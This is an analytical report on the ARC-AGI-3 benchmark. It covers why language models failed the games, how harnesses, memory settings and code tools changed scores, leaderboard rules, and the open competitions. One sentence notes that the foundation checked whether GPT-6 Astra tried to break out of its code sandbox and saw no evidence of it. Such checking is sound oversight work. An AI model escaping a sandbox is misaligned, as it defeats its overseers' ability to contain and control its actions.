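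The comparison also favours a player who thinks for a long time before acting. In eighteen completed recordings of people playing ls20, Aioanei and colleagues measured a median pause of 0.46 seconds after ordinary actions and 0.96 seconds after actions that changed the figure in the corner. People often find it easier to press a key and see what happens than to work it out. A model can reason at length before every action without lowering its score. Astra needed less experience of the games than people did, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure, but the figures don't show that it learned them in less time or with less effort.

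The foundation found that a frontier model generally plays about as efficiently as people if it has worked out the rules, and makes no progress if it hasn't. The foundation, which had predicted a lasting gap in efficiency, calls this a "more binary-like pattern".

This is partly because the games are deterministic, so a player who knows the rules can work out a whole route without making a move. Exploration does require actions, but a model that chooses its experiments well needs only a few.

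The cut-off at five times the human baseline could also produce some of the pattern, because it keeps very slow successes out of the recordings. But a model could still finish at two to four times the baseline, so the cut-off can't explain why Astra usually finished below the baseline.

A similar pattern appeared in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, which used a different setup. An older model, GPT-5.5, wrote and tested programs that simulated the games. It finished 15 of the 25 public games and averaged 58.12% across all 25. Fifteen perfect games and ten zeros would give 60%. The unfinished games probably contributed something to the average, but most of the finished ones must have scored well, and some of the unfinished ones scored near zero.

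A model can finish a level efficiently without understanding it, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59. Four ls20 recordings of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the small open model that Aioanei and colleagues studied, provide another example. In three of the four games, it finished level 2 in 45 actions, as few as the fastest person and far below the baseline of 123. On level 3 it took between 78 and 160 actions, against a baseline of 73. When one of that level's strips threw it across the maze, the model attributed the movement to a fault in its own code, a teleport or moving walls. Near-human efficiency is better evidence of understanding when it lasts through the later levels, as it did in Astra's runs.

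### Could the early models see the grid?

The standard harness sends each screen as text, so a model has to recognise shapes in 4,096 separate cells. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that this was the main obstacle. Banwait, an independent researcher, had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of ls20 once in each of several formats. The model reached the goal in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture of the screen, but never reached it in 200 to 300 actions when given the raw numbers.

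One trial per format is very little evidence, as Banwait acknowledges. Some of the figures are also puzzling. In its best trial, in which it could also run code, the model finished the level in six actions, but the fastest person in the ls20 recordings needed 13, and Qwen used seven just to get from the white plus to the goal. Banwait may have counted something other than single moves.

Banwait's second test suggests a different explanation, that the model didn't know the game's rules. On a harder level of ls20, the model failed with screenshots alone but succeeded in six actions after reading a briefing on what the objects were and how they worked. The briefing gave the model rules that aren't visible on the screen.

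The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that neither the text format nor perception of the grid was holding models back, because Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of the game tr87 in the bare setup and 97.1% in a harness from Duke University. This conclusion goes too far. The Duke harness let the model run Python code on its past observations, and code can find an object in a grid that the model would miss when reading the text.

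Poor perception may explain some failures but not others. Opus 4.7 correctly described the rotating container and the paint in cd82, so it could see what it needed there. In dc22, it took 295 actions without finding the object it controlled, which looks more like a failure of perception. Later models did much better with grids in text form, so the format is not a fundamental barrier, though it may have been a serious one for weaker models.

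Misreading can also hurt a model's play after it has found a good rule. Aioanei and colleagues examined eight levels on which one of Qwen's attempts had gone much worse than another. In six of them, Qwen had found a useful rule in the worse attempt but then misread evidence already in the output of its own programs. In ft09, for instance, it had copied one cell wrongly. When the researchers gave it the correct fact, it chose the same next step as a successful attempt in 8 of 16 tries. When they only advised it to check its work, it chose that step in none of 16.

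### Did they explore too little?

A model can see everything on the screen and still fail because it never tries an action it needs. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a program that writes its own model of each game and directs its exploration towards interactions it knows little about. The researchers compared recordings by hand with this guidance on and off. Without it, the program repeated similar moves or rearranged the same blocks in su15, g50t, dc22 and sk48, leaving other objects untested. The largest losses occurred when it failed to discover a mechanic that the level required.

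Qwen's games include a simple case of this. In all six successful attempts at level 2 of cn04, the model clicked on a second piece within nine actions. In a failed attempt, it pressed one key, concluded that only one piece could move, and never clicked on another.

Poor exploration may also be a weakness outside these games. *RoboQuest* (2026) tests models on simulated physical tasks that require searching for hidden information. GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol failed most of the tasks, even though they could reliably carry out the physical skills once they had the information. The researchers traced where 931 unmet requirements began in 384 failed attempts by Astra. For all three models, most problems began with missing evidence or a wrong decision rather than a badly executed action.

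In the games, poor exploration is hard to separate from a wrong theory. The model in cn04 stopped exploring because it believed only one piece could move, and Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets in ka59 because it believed clicks filled them.

### Did they trust wrong theories?

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* suggests that its program may have failed by committing too early to a single wrong model of a game. The best numbers on this come from Aioanei and colleagues, who selected 109 of Qwen's games that had ended partway and assigned each a main cause of failure. The most common cause was a wrong theory of the level, in 38 games.

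In the 50 games that were examined more closely, Qwen always stated a rule, but it properly tested the rule before relying on it in only 11. It partly tested the rule in 25 and didn't test it at all in 14. In 32 of the games, it carried on despite evidence against what it was doing.

Qwen completed fewer levels after the researchers trained it to check its theories more often. The share of its stated rules that it checked against the game record rose from 18% to 82%, but on 30 games kept out of the training, the number of levels it completed fell from 141 to 55. The checking itself may not have caused the drop, because the trained model also wrote much longer replies under the same time limit. Every training example included a check, so the model had no chance to learn when a check was unnecessary.

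### Did they forget what they had worked out?

After GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, OpenAI's staff read some of its recordings and, like the foundation, found that the model "didn't appear too bright". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the standard harness. Without its private reasoning from earlier turns, Sol had to reinterpret the game on every turn from its past moves and short notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 grids at one character per cell.

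Lost memory is a good explanation for GPT-5.5's behaviour. A model that has to interpret the game afresh on every turn could easily suggest Tetris on one turn and Pong on the next, even if it were able to stick to a theory it remembered. Lost memory could also explain part of Opus 4.7's failure in ar25. If the same limit applied to that run, what Opus wrote about the mirror at action 4 would have disappeared long before action 227, unless Opus kept repeating it.

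Forgetting doesn't explain the failure in cd82, where Opus made its two observations only two actions apart and recorded both. In ka59, the problem was that Opus remembered a false theory from one level to the next. Qwen played in a harness that kept much more of the conversation, and only six of its 109 failed games failed mainly because a rule was lost when the history became too long.

The foundation had attributed Sol's failures to weak planning, based on similar recordings. OpenAI tested its own explanation by changing the memory settings, which nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games. Many of the failures that looked like poor planning were therefore at least partly failures of memory. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepted such general-purpose settings as fair. Opus 4.7's recordings are better explained by a wrong theory of the game and too little exploration to expose the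 error.

### Reading reasoning as a record of causes

The text a model writes before an action may not be the reason for the action. Qwen walked to the goal in ls20 believing it had collected the white plus, but it would have taken the same route with a correct theory. A model can also follow a rule without stating it, so Opus 4.7 may have noticed the mirror even though it "never verbalized" the mirror rule.

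Readers also disagree about what the text shows. Aioanei and colleagues used AI agents to read Qwen's games, much as the foundation had done in May, and then had 32 of the games read again without access to the first results. The second reading found that the model had tested its rule in 21 games, while the first had found this in only 8. Agreement between the two readings was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The foundation had a person check its findings but didn't publish a measure of agreement or report how often each of the three errors it identified occurred.

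Someone who knows how a game ended can easily mistake the most visible error for the cause. In one attempt at level 4 of vc33, Qwen sent seven clicks at once. The fourth turned a bar orange and the fifth turned it grey again, so the model's pictures of the screen showed the bar only in grey. Qwen left the bar out of its measurements and lost the level.

To test whether this mattered, Aioanei and colleagues repeatedly restored the game and the conversation to that point and let the model continue. It finished the level in 9 of 20 attempts without help and in 17 of 20 when given a note about the orange colour, so missing the colour was evidently part of the problem. At similar points in three other games, the model finished 14 of 30 attempts with such a note and 14 of 30 without it.

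In the second round of this experiment, the model started from positions in four games it had originally lost and recovered without help in 19 of 40 attempts. A recording of one failure therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't have succeeded from the same position. The foundation runs each game roughly three times, which gives only a little protection against such bad luck.

The recordings also come only from the easier public games, and mostly from their early levels. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use* has opening screens for 117 of the 183 public levels, because none of the five models whose results it collects reached the other 66.

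Astra reached far more of the later levels, but its best runs show less of its reasoning because the Provider Adapter passes that reasoning from one turn to the next in a form the foundation can't read. The foundation can still count Astra's actions in those runs.

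## How much the surrounding software changes the score

Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around ls20, ft09 and vc33, three games it had already published. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not yet seen. In a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, compared with 0.0% in the foundation's bare setup. On the game bp35, it scored 0.0% in both setups.

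The foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that specially engineered harnesses aren't a useful way to measure progress towards AGI, because good results on games the engineers have seen don't carry over to games they haven't. The Duke result is a poor example of this. The engineers had seen neither tr87 nor bp35, and their harness carried over to tr87. It failed on bp35, but that is one of the hardest public games for people, and only two of 14 human players finished it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the Duke harness at 50.2% for the whole public set, a score its makers reported themselves.

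The paper also attributes the jump on tr87 to "the right handcrafted strategy". But elsewhere it describes the Duke harness as a way for the model to run Python code on the record of its past moves, which is a tool rather than a strategy.

People can help a model with these games by writing down a strategy for it, giving it general tools (above all the ability to write and run programs), or letting it keep more of what it has already seen and thought. Which kind of help a model gets matters for the dispute over fair testing, but most harnesses combine them, so it is rarely clear which kind raised a score.

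### Searching a record of the game

Each screen has 4,096 cells, so a few dozen screens can reach the limit on how much text a harness passes to the model. The simplest fix is to drop the oldest screens. The Duke harness instead keeps a log of the whole game, which the model searches with small programs it writes. For example, to find out what opened a door, the model can look up the moments when the door changed without rereading everything else. With this harness, a model solved all three published games in about as many actions as people needed.

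The Duke group's later paper, *PRO-LONG* (2026), reduces the idea to a simple coding agent with a complete log. In one run on the game s5i5, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed every logged action to check whether its own simulation of the game predicted the recorded screens. On the public games, with a limit of 500 actions, PRO-LONG scored within two to four percentage points of the strongest earlier harnesses at about a fifth of their token cost.

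Arcgentica, a harness from the company Symbolica AI, saves memory by dividing up the work. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, never interacts with the game directly. It assigns jobs to other copies, which return short summaries. Because the orchestrator's memory holds these summaries rather than grids, it can stick to a plan for longer.

Symbolica AI announced a score of 36% on the public games on the day the benchmark appeared or the day after. The Hacker News discussion was titled *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*. According to lairv, in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the harness's makers said it wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. The harness's way of dividing up work would be useful for many long tasks, but the prompts also contributed to the 36%, and nobody has published a score without them.

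Another commenter, falcor84, disagreed with the foundation's decision to exclude harnesses, arguing that the hidden games should expose any harness that overfits to the public ones. That is a good argument for testing harnesses on the hidden games, but only the foundation can do so. Its competition does test entries on secret games, but the entries run without an internet connection, so they can't use the commercial frontier models.

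### Writing the rules as a program

The most successful harnesses of summer 2026 had the model write its theory of how a game works as a program. In Schema, the program takes the current state of the game and an action, and predicts what will happen. The harness checks the program against everything the model has seen, a step its makers call certification. The model can then use the program to search for a winning route without using actions in the real game. As it carries out the route, it can compare the program's predictions with the screen.

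*Schema* compares its harness with the foundation's basic setup, using the same models on the 25 public games. It reports that across four configurations, scores rose from between 1.2% and 20.2% to between 86.1% and 99.2%, and the number of games won rose from at most six to at least 22.

Certification addresses one of the errors in the foundation's recordings, in which a model draws a rule from one level that doesn't fit the rest of the game. When the researchers removed this check, one revision changed how a program identified the active piece. The program became better at predicting the current level, but its agreement with the game's history fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check in place, the final program reproduced 99.6% of the history.

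None of this requires telling the model the rules of a particular game, but the harness still contains a good deal of human thought about how to investigate one. For example, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* prints a prompt that tells the model to write a function with exactly two inputs, the state and the action. The function must return the new state and whether the attempt is still running, won or lost. It must also explain the screens through general mechanics, and the prompt forbids loading recorded observations into it.

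A scientist might give a student similar advice, but it also suits these games well because they are deterministic. Testing for exact agreement with past results makes sense only if the same action always has the same effect. The harness designers knew this was true of the games, while the human participants had to assume it or find it out.

NVIDIA reused an agent, Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), that it had built to improve kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. In that earlier work, AVO explored more than 500 directions and kept 40 versions, the best of them up to 10.5% faster than a leading hand-written kernel. The agent inspects the current state of its work, plans a change, makes it and tests the result, keeping notes in a permanent memory. A supervisor watches the process and can step in when progress stalls.

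For ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA kept the agent and replaced the task-specific tools and the evaluation. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Opus 5 then completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100. This result is better evidence for general tools than a result from a harness designed around the games would be, although the tools that connected the agent to the games were new.

NVIDIA describes the result as a rise from 30% to 100%, but the two figures come from different games. The 30% is the foundation's score for Opus 5 on the semi-private set. A fair comparison would need the model's score on the public games without AVO.

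The table shows where each of these scores comes from.

| Harness | Model | Score without it | Score with it | Games | Who ran the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 97.1% | Variant of tr87 | The foundation |
| Duke | Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | bp35 | The foundation |
| Arcgentica | Opus 4.6 | – | 36% | Public set | Symbolica AI |
| Schema | Four configurations | 1.2–20.2% | 86.1–99.2% | Public set | Its authors |
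| AVO | Opus 5 | 30.2% (semi-private set) | 100% | Public set | NVIDIA |

### The official and community leaderboards

The foundation keeps scores like these off its official leaderboard because it wants to show how models deal with problems nobody has prepared them for. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of preparation. A developer can tune a system to the particular public games, or to games of this type in general, for example by training a model on thousands of imitations or by choosing tools that suit the format. The foundation counts both as overfitting. Most researchers wouldn't use the word for the second kind, since a system tuned this way could still do well on new ARC-AGI-3 games, but the foundation argues that it would do no better at anything else.

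Under its testing policy, ARC Prize chooses which models to test for the official leaderboard, and a commercial provider must earn more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with enough customers to earn that much has to make models that are good at more than one benchmark. Each score comes from a single run. Three outside academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the policy but not the individual results.

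Anyone can submit a harness to the separate community leaderboard, as long as it is general-purpose and reproducible. Entrants report their own scores, and all the ARC-AGI-3 entries use the public games. The foundation may verify an exceptional entry on the semi-private games if its code is open, it runs in under 12 hours and costs no more than $10,000.

A verified entry's public and semi-private scores must also be within 15 percentage points of each other. The policy says the public games are harder, so the semi-private score should be higher. The technical paper says the public games are easier. The scores the foundation has released for Opus 4.8 (4.9% public, 1.5% semi-private) and GPT-5.6 Sol (13.3% public, 7.8% semi-private) are consistent with the paper. If the public games are easier, the harness scores in the table overstate how the same systems would score on the hidden games, by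 an unknown amount.

The community entries also show that adding tools does not guarantee a high score. In May the foundation adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, and gave it memory and the ability to run code. It scored 5.2% on the public games and cost $2,912 to run. The Duke harness, which also relied on running code, had a reported score of 50.2% two months earlier. The comparison is rough because the two may have used different models and some of the public games changed in between. A model still has to use its tools well, and a harness can make this easier or harder. Tufa Labs noted that hand-crafted tools hurt its competition entry.

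The foundation's own Human Intelligence Harness, which it describes as having "maximum human intelligence" built in, scored 95.3% in April, when the best model without such help was still below 1% on the semi-private games. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily mistake the first for a breakthrough in AI.

By the end of July, three more entries had reported at least 99%: baseline1, Retrodict and Tycho. All three have the model check its theory of the game against what has already happened. Running them on the 25 games cost $400, $654 and $2,986, respectively. Newer models also contributed to these scores, so the rise from 50.2% in March isn't due only to better harnesses.

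### Two settings and a higher score

OpenAI tried a much smaller change. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved a long-standing mathematics problem and finished Pokémon FireRed. On 29 July, OpenAI published an experiment in which it let Sol retain more information but gave it no strategy or code tools.

As the recordings had shown, the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI instead ran the games through its Responses API, the interface it recommends to programmers. Each request includes the ID of the previous response, which keeps the earlier reasoning in the conversation, so a plan Sol made on turn 20 was still available on turn 21. Because Sol no longer had to interpret the game from the beginning each time, it spent less time thinking before each action. It also followed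 more coherent strategies.

The other setting, compaction, replaces the oldest messages with a summary when a conversation grows too long, whereas the standard harness deletes them. The summary keeps lessons from the early levels, which the later levels build on. Compaction also shortens the conversation, and OpenAI says models can do slightly worse when their context is nearly full.

OpenAI set the limit at 175,000 tokens, while the standard harness allows 175,000 characters. The two limits are nearly the same, because most of the text in these games consists of grids, and OpenAI's software turns each character of a grid into one token. With ordinary English, OpenAI's limit would have given Sol much more room, because a token covers several characters.

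With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the foundation's leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI published only the combined score, so the experiment doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and it chose the settings after looking at recordings of Sol's failures on the same public games. But ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already used both settings. OpenAI also said that generic harnesses had produced surprisingly low scores before by dropping a model's reasoning.

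Schema's makers reported that Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games in their harness, according to an announcement quoted by the Hacker News user westurner. Sol scored 13% in the bare setup and 38% with better memory. Schema also gave it tools and a method for using them. Different teams ran the tests, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but memory alone clearly didn't account for most of the gap in July.

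OpenAI also used the foundation's recordings to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. The foundation has never published such a figure. If the estimate is right, Sol with its memory restored was still about ten points below the average tester on the public games.

Some reports again compared scores from different sets of games. The Decoder wrote that Sol's 38.3% beat the record of 30.2% that Anthropic's Opus 5 had set five days before, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. In the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was 58% of its public score. If the same ratio held with better memory, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus 5. This is a rough guess, because the ratio could change as a model improves.

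### Chollet's answer

The foundation first defended its setup by saying that a standard interface without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair. The Decoder questioned whether the interface was the same for everyone. The foundation may have tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

Chollet then ruled out harnesses that people had made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about its format, but accepted general settings "that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer can use. He also said that the foundation had been discussing with OpenAI how best to test its models, especially with regard to compaction. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the foundation reported the settings and costs clearly.

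This concession covered memory but not strategy, and it left the status of general tools less clear. Claude Code and Codex might seem acceptable by Chollet's criterion, because they are coding agents that their makers sell to everyone and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. Under its testing policy, however, the foundation keeps code execution off by default and promises to declare any exception. It also rules out web search, because a search could leak the semi-private games. It is cautious about code for a separate reason: the human participants couldn't run any.

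### Astra in both setups

Five weeks after OpenAI's experiment, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra twice, once in its standard harness and once in the new Provider Adapter.

The standard harness is deliberately simple. According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Agent*, a model can name an action in ordinary text or return exactly one action in a structured format. A click must include two coordinates, each from 0 to 63. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness prompts the model again.

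The Provider Adapter runs the same games but uses the features a company designed for long conversations. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction, the two features from OpenAI's July experiment.

ARC Prize published the following scores for the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Cost with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $23,457 |
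| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the adapter, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9%, and its worst score was 34 points higher than its best without it. Runs with the adapter cost 34% to 60% less, depending on the setting. Astra finished the same game at the same setting in both harnesses in 167 cases, counting both public and semi-private games. In those cases, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and was about 3.7 times as fast.

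These results are stronger evidence than OpenAI's own experiment, because the foundation ran the tests and used games that OpenAI hadn't published or studied. They confirm that the standard harness had greatly lowered the scores of OpenAI's models.

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. The cause may be that this harness keeps the model's replies but discards its private reasoning. If so, the gap should disappear when the harness keeps both. With the adapter, which does keep both, Astra scored 98.0% with low reasoning and 96.7% with none, which fits this explanation. Both scores are so close to 100% that the 1.3-point difference could easily be chance.

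In the row for no reasoning, the score still rose by more than 61 points with the adapter. If that setting switches off private reasoning altogether, the adapter had none to retain, so something else must have helped, most likely compaction. A model that thinks in its replies writes longer ones, so the standard harness would reach its limit sooner and start deleting screens and notes from the early levels. Losing these may have hurt Astra's score at least as much as losing private reasoning. The foundation could test this by switching on one feature at a time.

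OpenAI wrote in the opening paragraph of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", but did not name the setup there. TNW reports that OpenAI had given journalists a figure of 98.6% in advance. That figure matches the adapter score at maximum effort, while 99.9% is the highest of the six adapter scores. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use "benchmaxxing" to mean running a test under different conditions until the score improves. Here the choice of harness made a very large difference, but the choice of effort setting made little, since all six adapter scores lie within about three points of each other.

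The model mattered too, so TNW's headline that OpenAI's number "came from a harness, not the model" overstates the harness's role. Sol had the same two kinds of help in July and reached only 38.3%, on games that appear to be easier. The settings only let Astra use what it had worked out itself. OpenAI also sells the settings, and TNW notes that any developer can use them, which weakens its argument that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model.

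The foundation's third test of Astra used the PRO-LONG harness, which added tools that let Astra write and run code in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The foundation saw no evidence that Astra tried to break out of it. The foundation published examples of Astra's programs but no score to compare with the other two setups.

### Which number is fair?

Since September the foundation has reported results from both setups and labelled each result with the setup used. It says the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model plays with the memory features its maker designed for it.

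The table gives the best published scores for four models. Faisal reports both scores for the two later OpenAI and Google models and the standard score for Fable 5.2. Fable's other score comes from the foundation's results list, which doesn't name the setup, though it was presumably the adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
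| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |

The models' ranking depends on the setup. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points in the standard harness but comes third with the adapter. The adapter scores are so close together that they hardly distinguish the models, so the standard scores are more useful for judging which model is best at these games.

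Standard scores partly measure how well a model takes notes, and GPT and Gemini models often took none before the foundation changed its prompt in June. In the table, Fable, the Claude model, gains the least from the adapter and the Gemini model gains the most, as one would expect if note-taking still made a difference. But Fable also had the least room to improve, and four models are too few to show whether note-taking explains the difference.

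The foundation treats deciding what to write down as part of the task. It argues that the standard harness gives a model all the information it needs, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. This is a reasonable demand of a general system. People who lose track of a long project can keep a diary, and a very capable model should learn to do the same when it is told through its harness that only its reply will be kept.

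It is less convincing as a comparison with people. In its testing policy, the foundation says it tries to give humans and AI the "exact same testing procedure", but the participants in San Francisco didn't forget their reasoning after every key press. A person who had to play that way, with only written notes and the most recent screens, would probably do much worse too. OpenAI's models had learned to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the standard harness took away something they normally rely on.

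Some conditions favour the model, however. In the standard harness, it gets an exact transcript of recent screens, while the human participants had to remember them without a scratch pad. No version of the test gives both the same memory. The Provider Adapter allows a closer comparison of how efficiently models and people learn these games, because it lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as a person does.

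The adapter has a drawback too, because outsiders have to take the company's features on trust. Anyone can read the standard harness's notes and check what the model knew on a given turn, but part of what the model carries forward with the adapter is hidden, and each company handles it differently. If a company improved its compaction without changing the model, the score could rise and outsiders wouldn't know why.

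Hand-written strategy differs from memory because it gives a model the advantage a person would get from reading a guide to solving the games. Chollet's exclusion of harnesses that contain such strategy therefore makes sense for a test of how systems cope with the unfamiliar. General tools are the hardest case to judge. A programmer who uses a computer is still intelligent, but participants with a computer might well have needed fewer actions. To compare models and people with tools, the foundation would need to test people with the same tools.

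### When the model brings its own method

The foundation predicted in its technical paper that the best ideas from independent harnesses would end up inside the companies' products. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which researchers got existing language models to write out their reasoning. OpenAI later trained models, starting with o1, to do this without being prompted.

Something similar has happened with ARC-AGI-3. In the spring, people had to tell a model to write a program that simulates the game and test it. By September, Astra was building such programs in PRO-LONG and using one of them to compare its predictions with the screen.

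Lehmann and colleagues, who built Tycho, have since measured how much their harness still adds. They tested Opus 4.8 in the summer, with one run per configuration, and later repeated the tests with four current models. In the later tests, every version of the harness scored close to the maximum on the public games, including one in which the model reasoned directly instead of relying on a program representing the game. With scores this high, they could no longer use them to detect any benefit from the program, so they compared the number of actions.

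OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models wrote and used such a program without being told to, and needed 2–6% fewer actions than without it. The Claude models used one only when the harness scheduled the work. They then needed 6–14% fewer actions, at about three times the cost. On these games, the method saved a few moves per level, whereas it had once made the difference between failing and succeeding.

The cost of a near-perfect score on the public games has also fallen about a hundredfold since the first version of Tycho. One run with GPT-6.2 Sol cost about $31 for all 25 games and took about 20% more actions than the best known route. Lehmann and colleagues say the decisive test would be to freeze the harness and run it on games that nobody could access while building it.

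## What the open competitions produced

The foundation's yearly contest comes close to the test that Lehmann and colleagues asked for, because it runs finished programs on the fully private games.

### The prize money and the rules

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 for the ARC-AGI-3 track. This was part of a $2 million pool that also covered the final year of ARC-AGI-2 and a prize for research papers. Some of the launch coverage suggested a much larger prize for solving ARC-AGI-3, including a headline in The Decoder that offered "$2M to any AI that matches untrained humans".

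| Prize | Total | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize | $700,000 | The first eligible entry to score 100% |
| Top scores | $75,000 | The five best entries at the end, with $40,000 for first place |
| Milestone, 30 June 2026 | $37,500 | The three best open-source entries so far, with $25,000 for first place |
| Milestone, 30 September 2026 | $37,500 | The same |

A team that came first at both milestones and again at the end, but stayed below 100%, would win $90,000.

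The grand prize also requires far more than matching an untrained person. People finished the game in fewer than half of the recorded human attempts at the public games, while a winning entry has to finish every game. An entry that played perfectly but missed the last level of one six-level game would lose 6/21 of that game's score. Over 55 games, that is about half a percentage point, so the entry would score 99.5% and not win the $700,000. If nobody wins the grand prize, the foundation offers it again in the next annual contest.

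Entries have no internet access, so they can't call models hosted by companies, such as GPT or Claude, and must include any model they use. Banwait, who entered the contest, says each entry is limited to one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 graphics card with 96 GB of memory, 176 GB of ordinary memory, and nine hours for the whole set of games. If a run covers all 55 private games, that is just under ten minutes per game, though a program can play several at once. People in San Francisco needed a median of 8.1 minutes for a successful attempt.

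The nine-hour limit changes what the score measures, because an entry that thinks too long about one game has less time for the others.

To win a prize, entrants must also publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. They can build on other people's models and software only if these are open source too. The milestone prizes exist partly to make teams publish halfway through the contest, so that rivals can learn from them.

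### The 2025 trial contest

The foundation tried out the format with the trial version of the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* gives the dates as 18 July to 19 August 2025 and names Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a partner. Entrants could practise on the three public games, and the foundation then tested eight of the twelve entries on three private ones. ARC Prize published these results for seven of them:

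| Entry | Method | Levels finished | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Network that predicts which actions change the screen | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Map of game states, with a network that ranks actions | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Map of screens, no learning | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random play guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
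| Fluxonian | Language model with a special-purpose programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play, with a language model that gets video | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

Blind Squirrel took second place even though Fluxonian had a higher score, because teams competed to finish the most levels. Fluxonian finished fewer than half as many levels but used only about a ninth of the actions.

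Dries Smit of Tufa Labs wrote the winning program, StochasticGoose. It uses a convolutional neural network, a fairly simple kind of network for recognising patterns in images. At first the program acts almost at random. After each action it checks whether the picture has changed, and it trains the network on the result. The network gradually learns to predict from the screen which actions will change it, and the program picks those more often. In a recording of the game vc33, the program made nearly 350 clicks without any effect before it learned which parts of the screen it could click. It did not work out what the game was about or how to win.

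Avoiding useless clicks helps a lot. If a screen has ten buttons of 16 cells each, only 160 of its 4,096 cells do anything, so a program that knows where the buttons are makes about 26 times as many real moves per click as one that clicks at random.

Will Dick's Blind Squirrel mapped the game as a graph of the states it had seen. It stopped using actions that changed nothing or only led it in a circle. When it finished a level, it worked backwards through the graph and marked how many actions each state had been from the win. It trained a small image network on these distances to rank the possible actions in any state by how promising they looked. It then played on with the retrained network until it won the game or reached its limit.

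Blind Squirrel therefore had a measure of progress, which StochasticGoose lacked, but only after finishing a level more or less by luck. StochasticGoose finished five more levels than Blind Squirrel but took more than twice as many actions, so the results don't show whether its method was better or it just made more attempts.

Both programs benefited because the trial games were deterministic, so a program had to learn only once that an action does nothing in a certain situation. The early levels also had short solutions, and wasted actions hardly mattered because entries were ranked by levels. ARC Prize admitted afterwards that some of the games were "too friendly to random search". The three entries that used language models finished eleven levels between them.

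The work this kind of search requires grows quickly as solutions get longer. With ten useful clicks available at each step, there are 1,000 possible sequences of three clicks and 100 million sequences of eight. A program can reduce these numbers by recognising states it has already visited, as Blind Squirrel did, but it still has to visit many states. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions per level finished, counting those it spent on levels it never solved. People in the Hannover workshops who finished ls20 needed at most 1,111 actions for all seven levels.

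The final benchmark gives a program that needs 100 times as many actions as a human on a level a score of 0.01% for that level, compared with 1% under the 2025 rules.

### The first milestone in June 2026

All three prizewinners at the first milestone used language models small enough to run on the contest's single GPU. ARC Prize describes how the winning entries worked.

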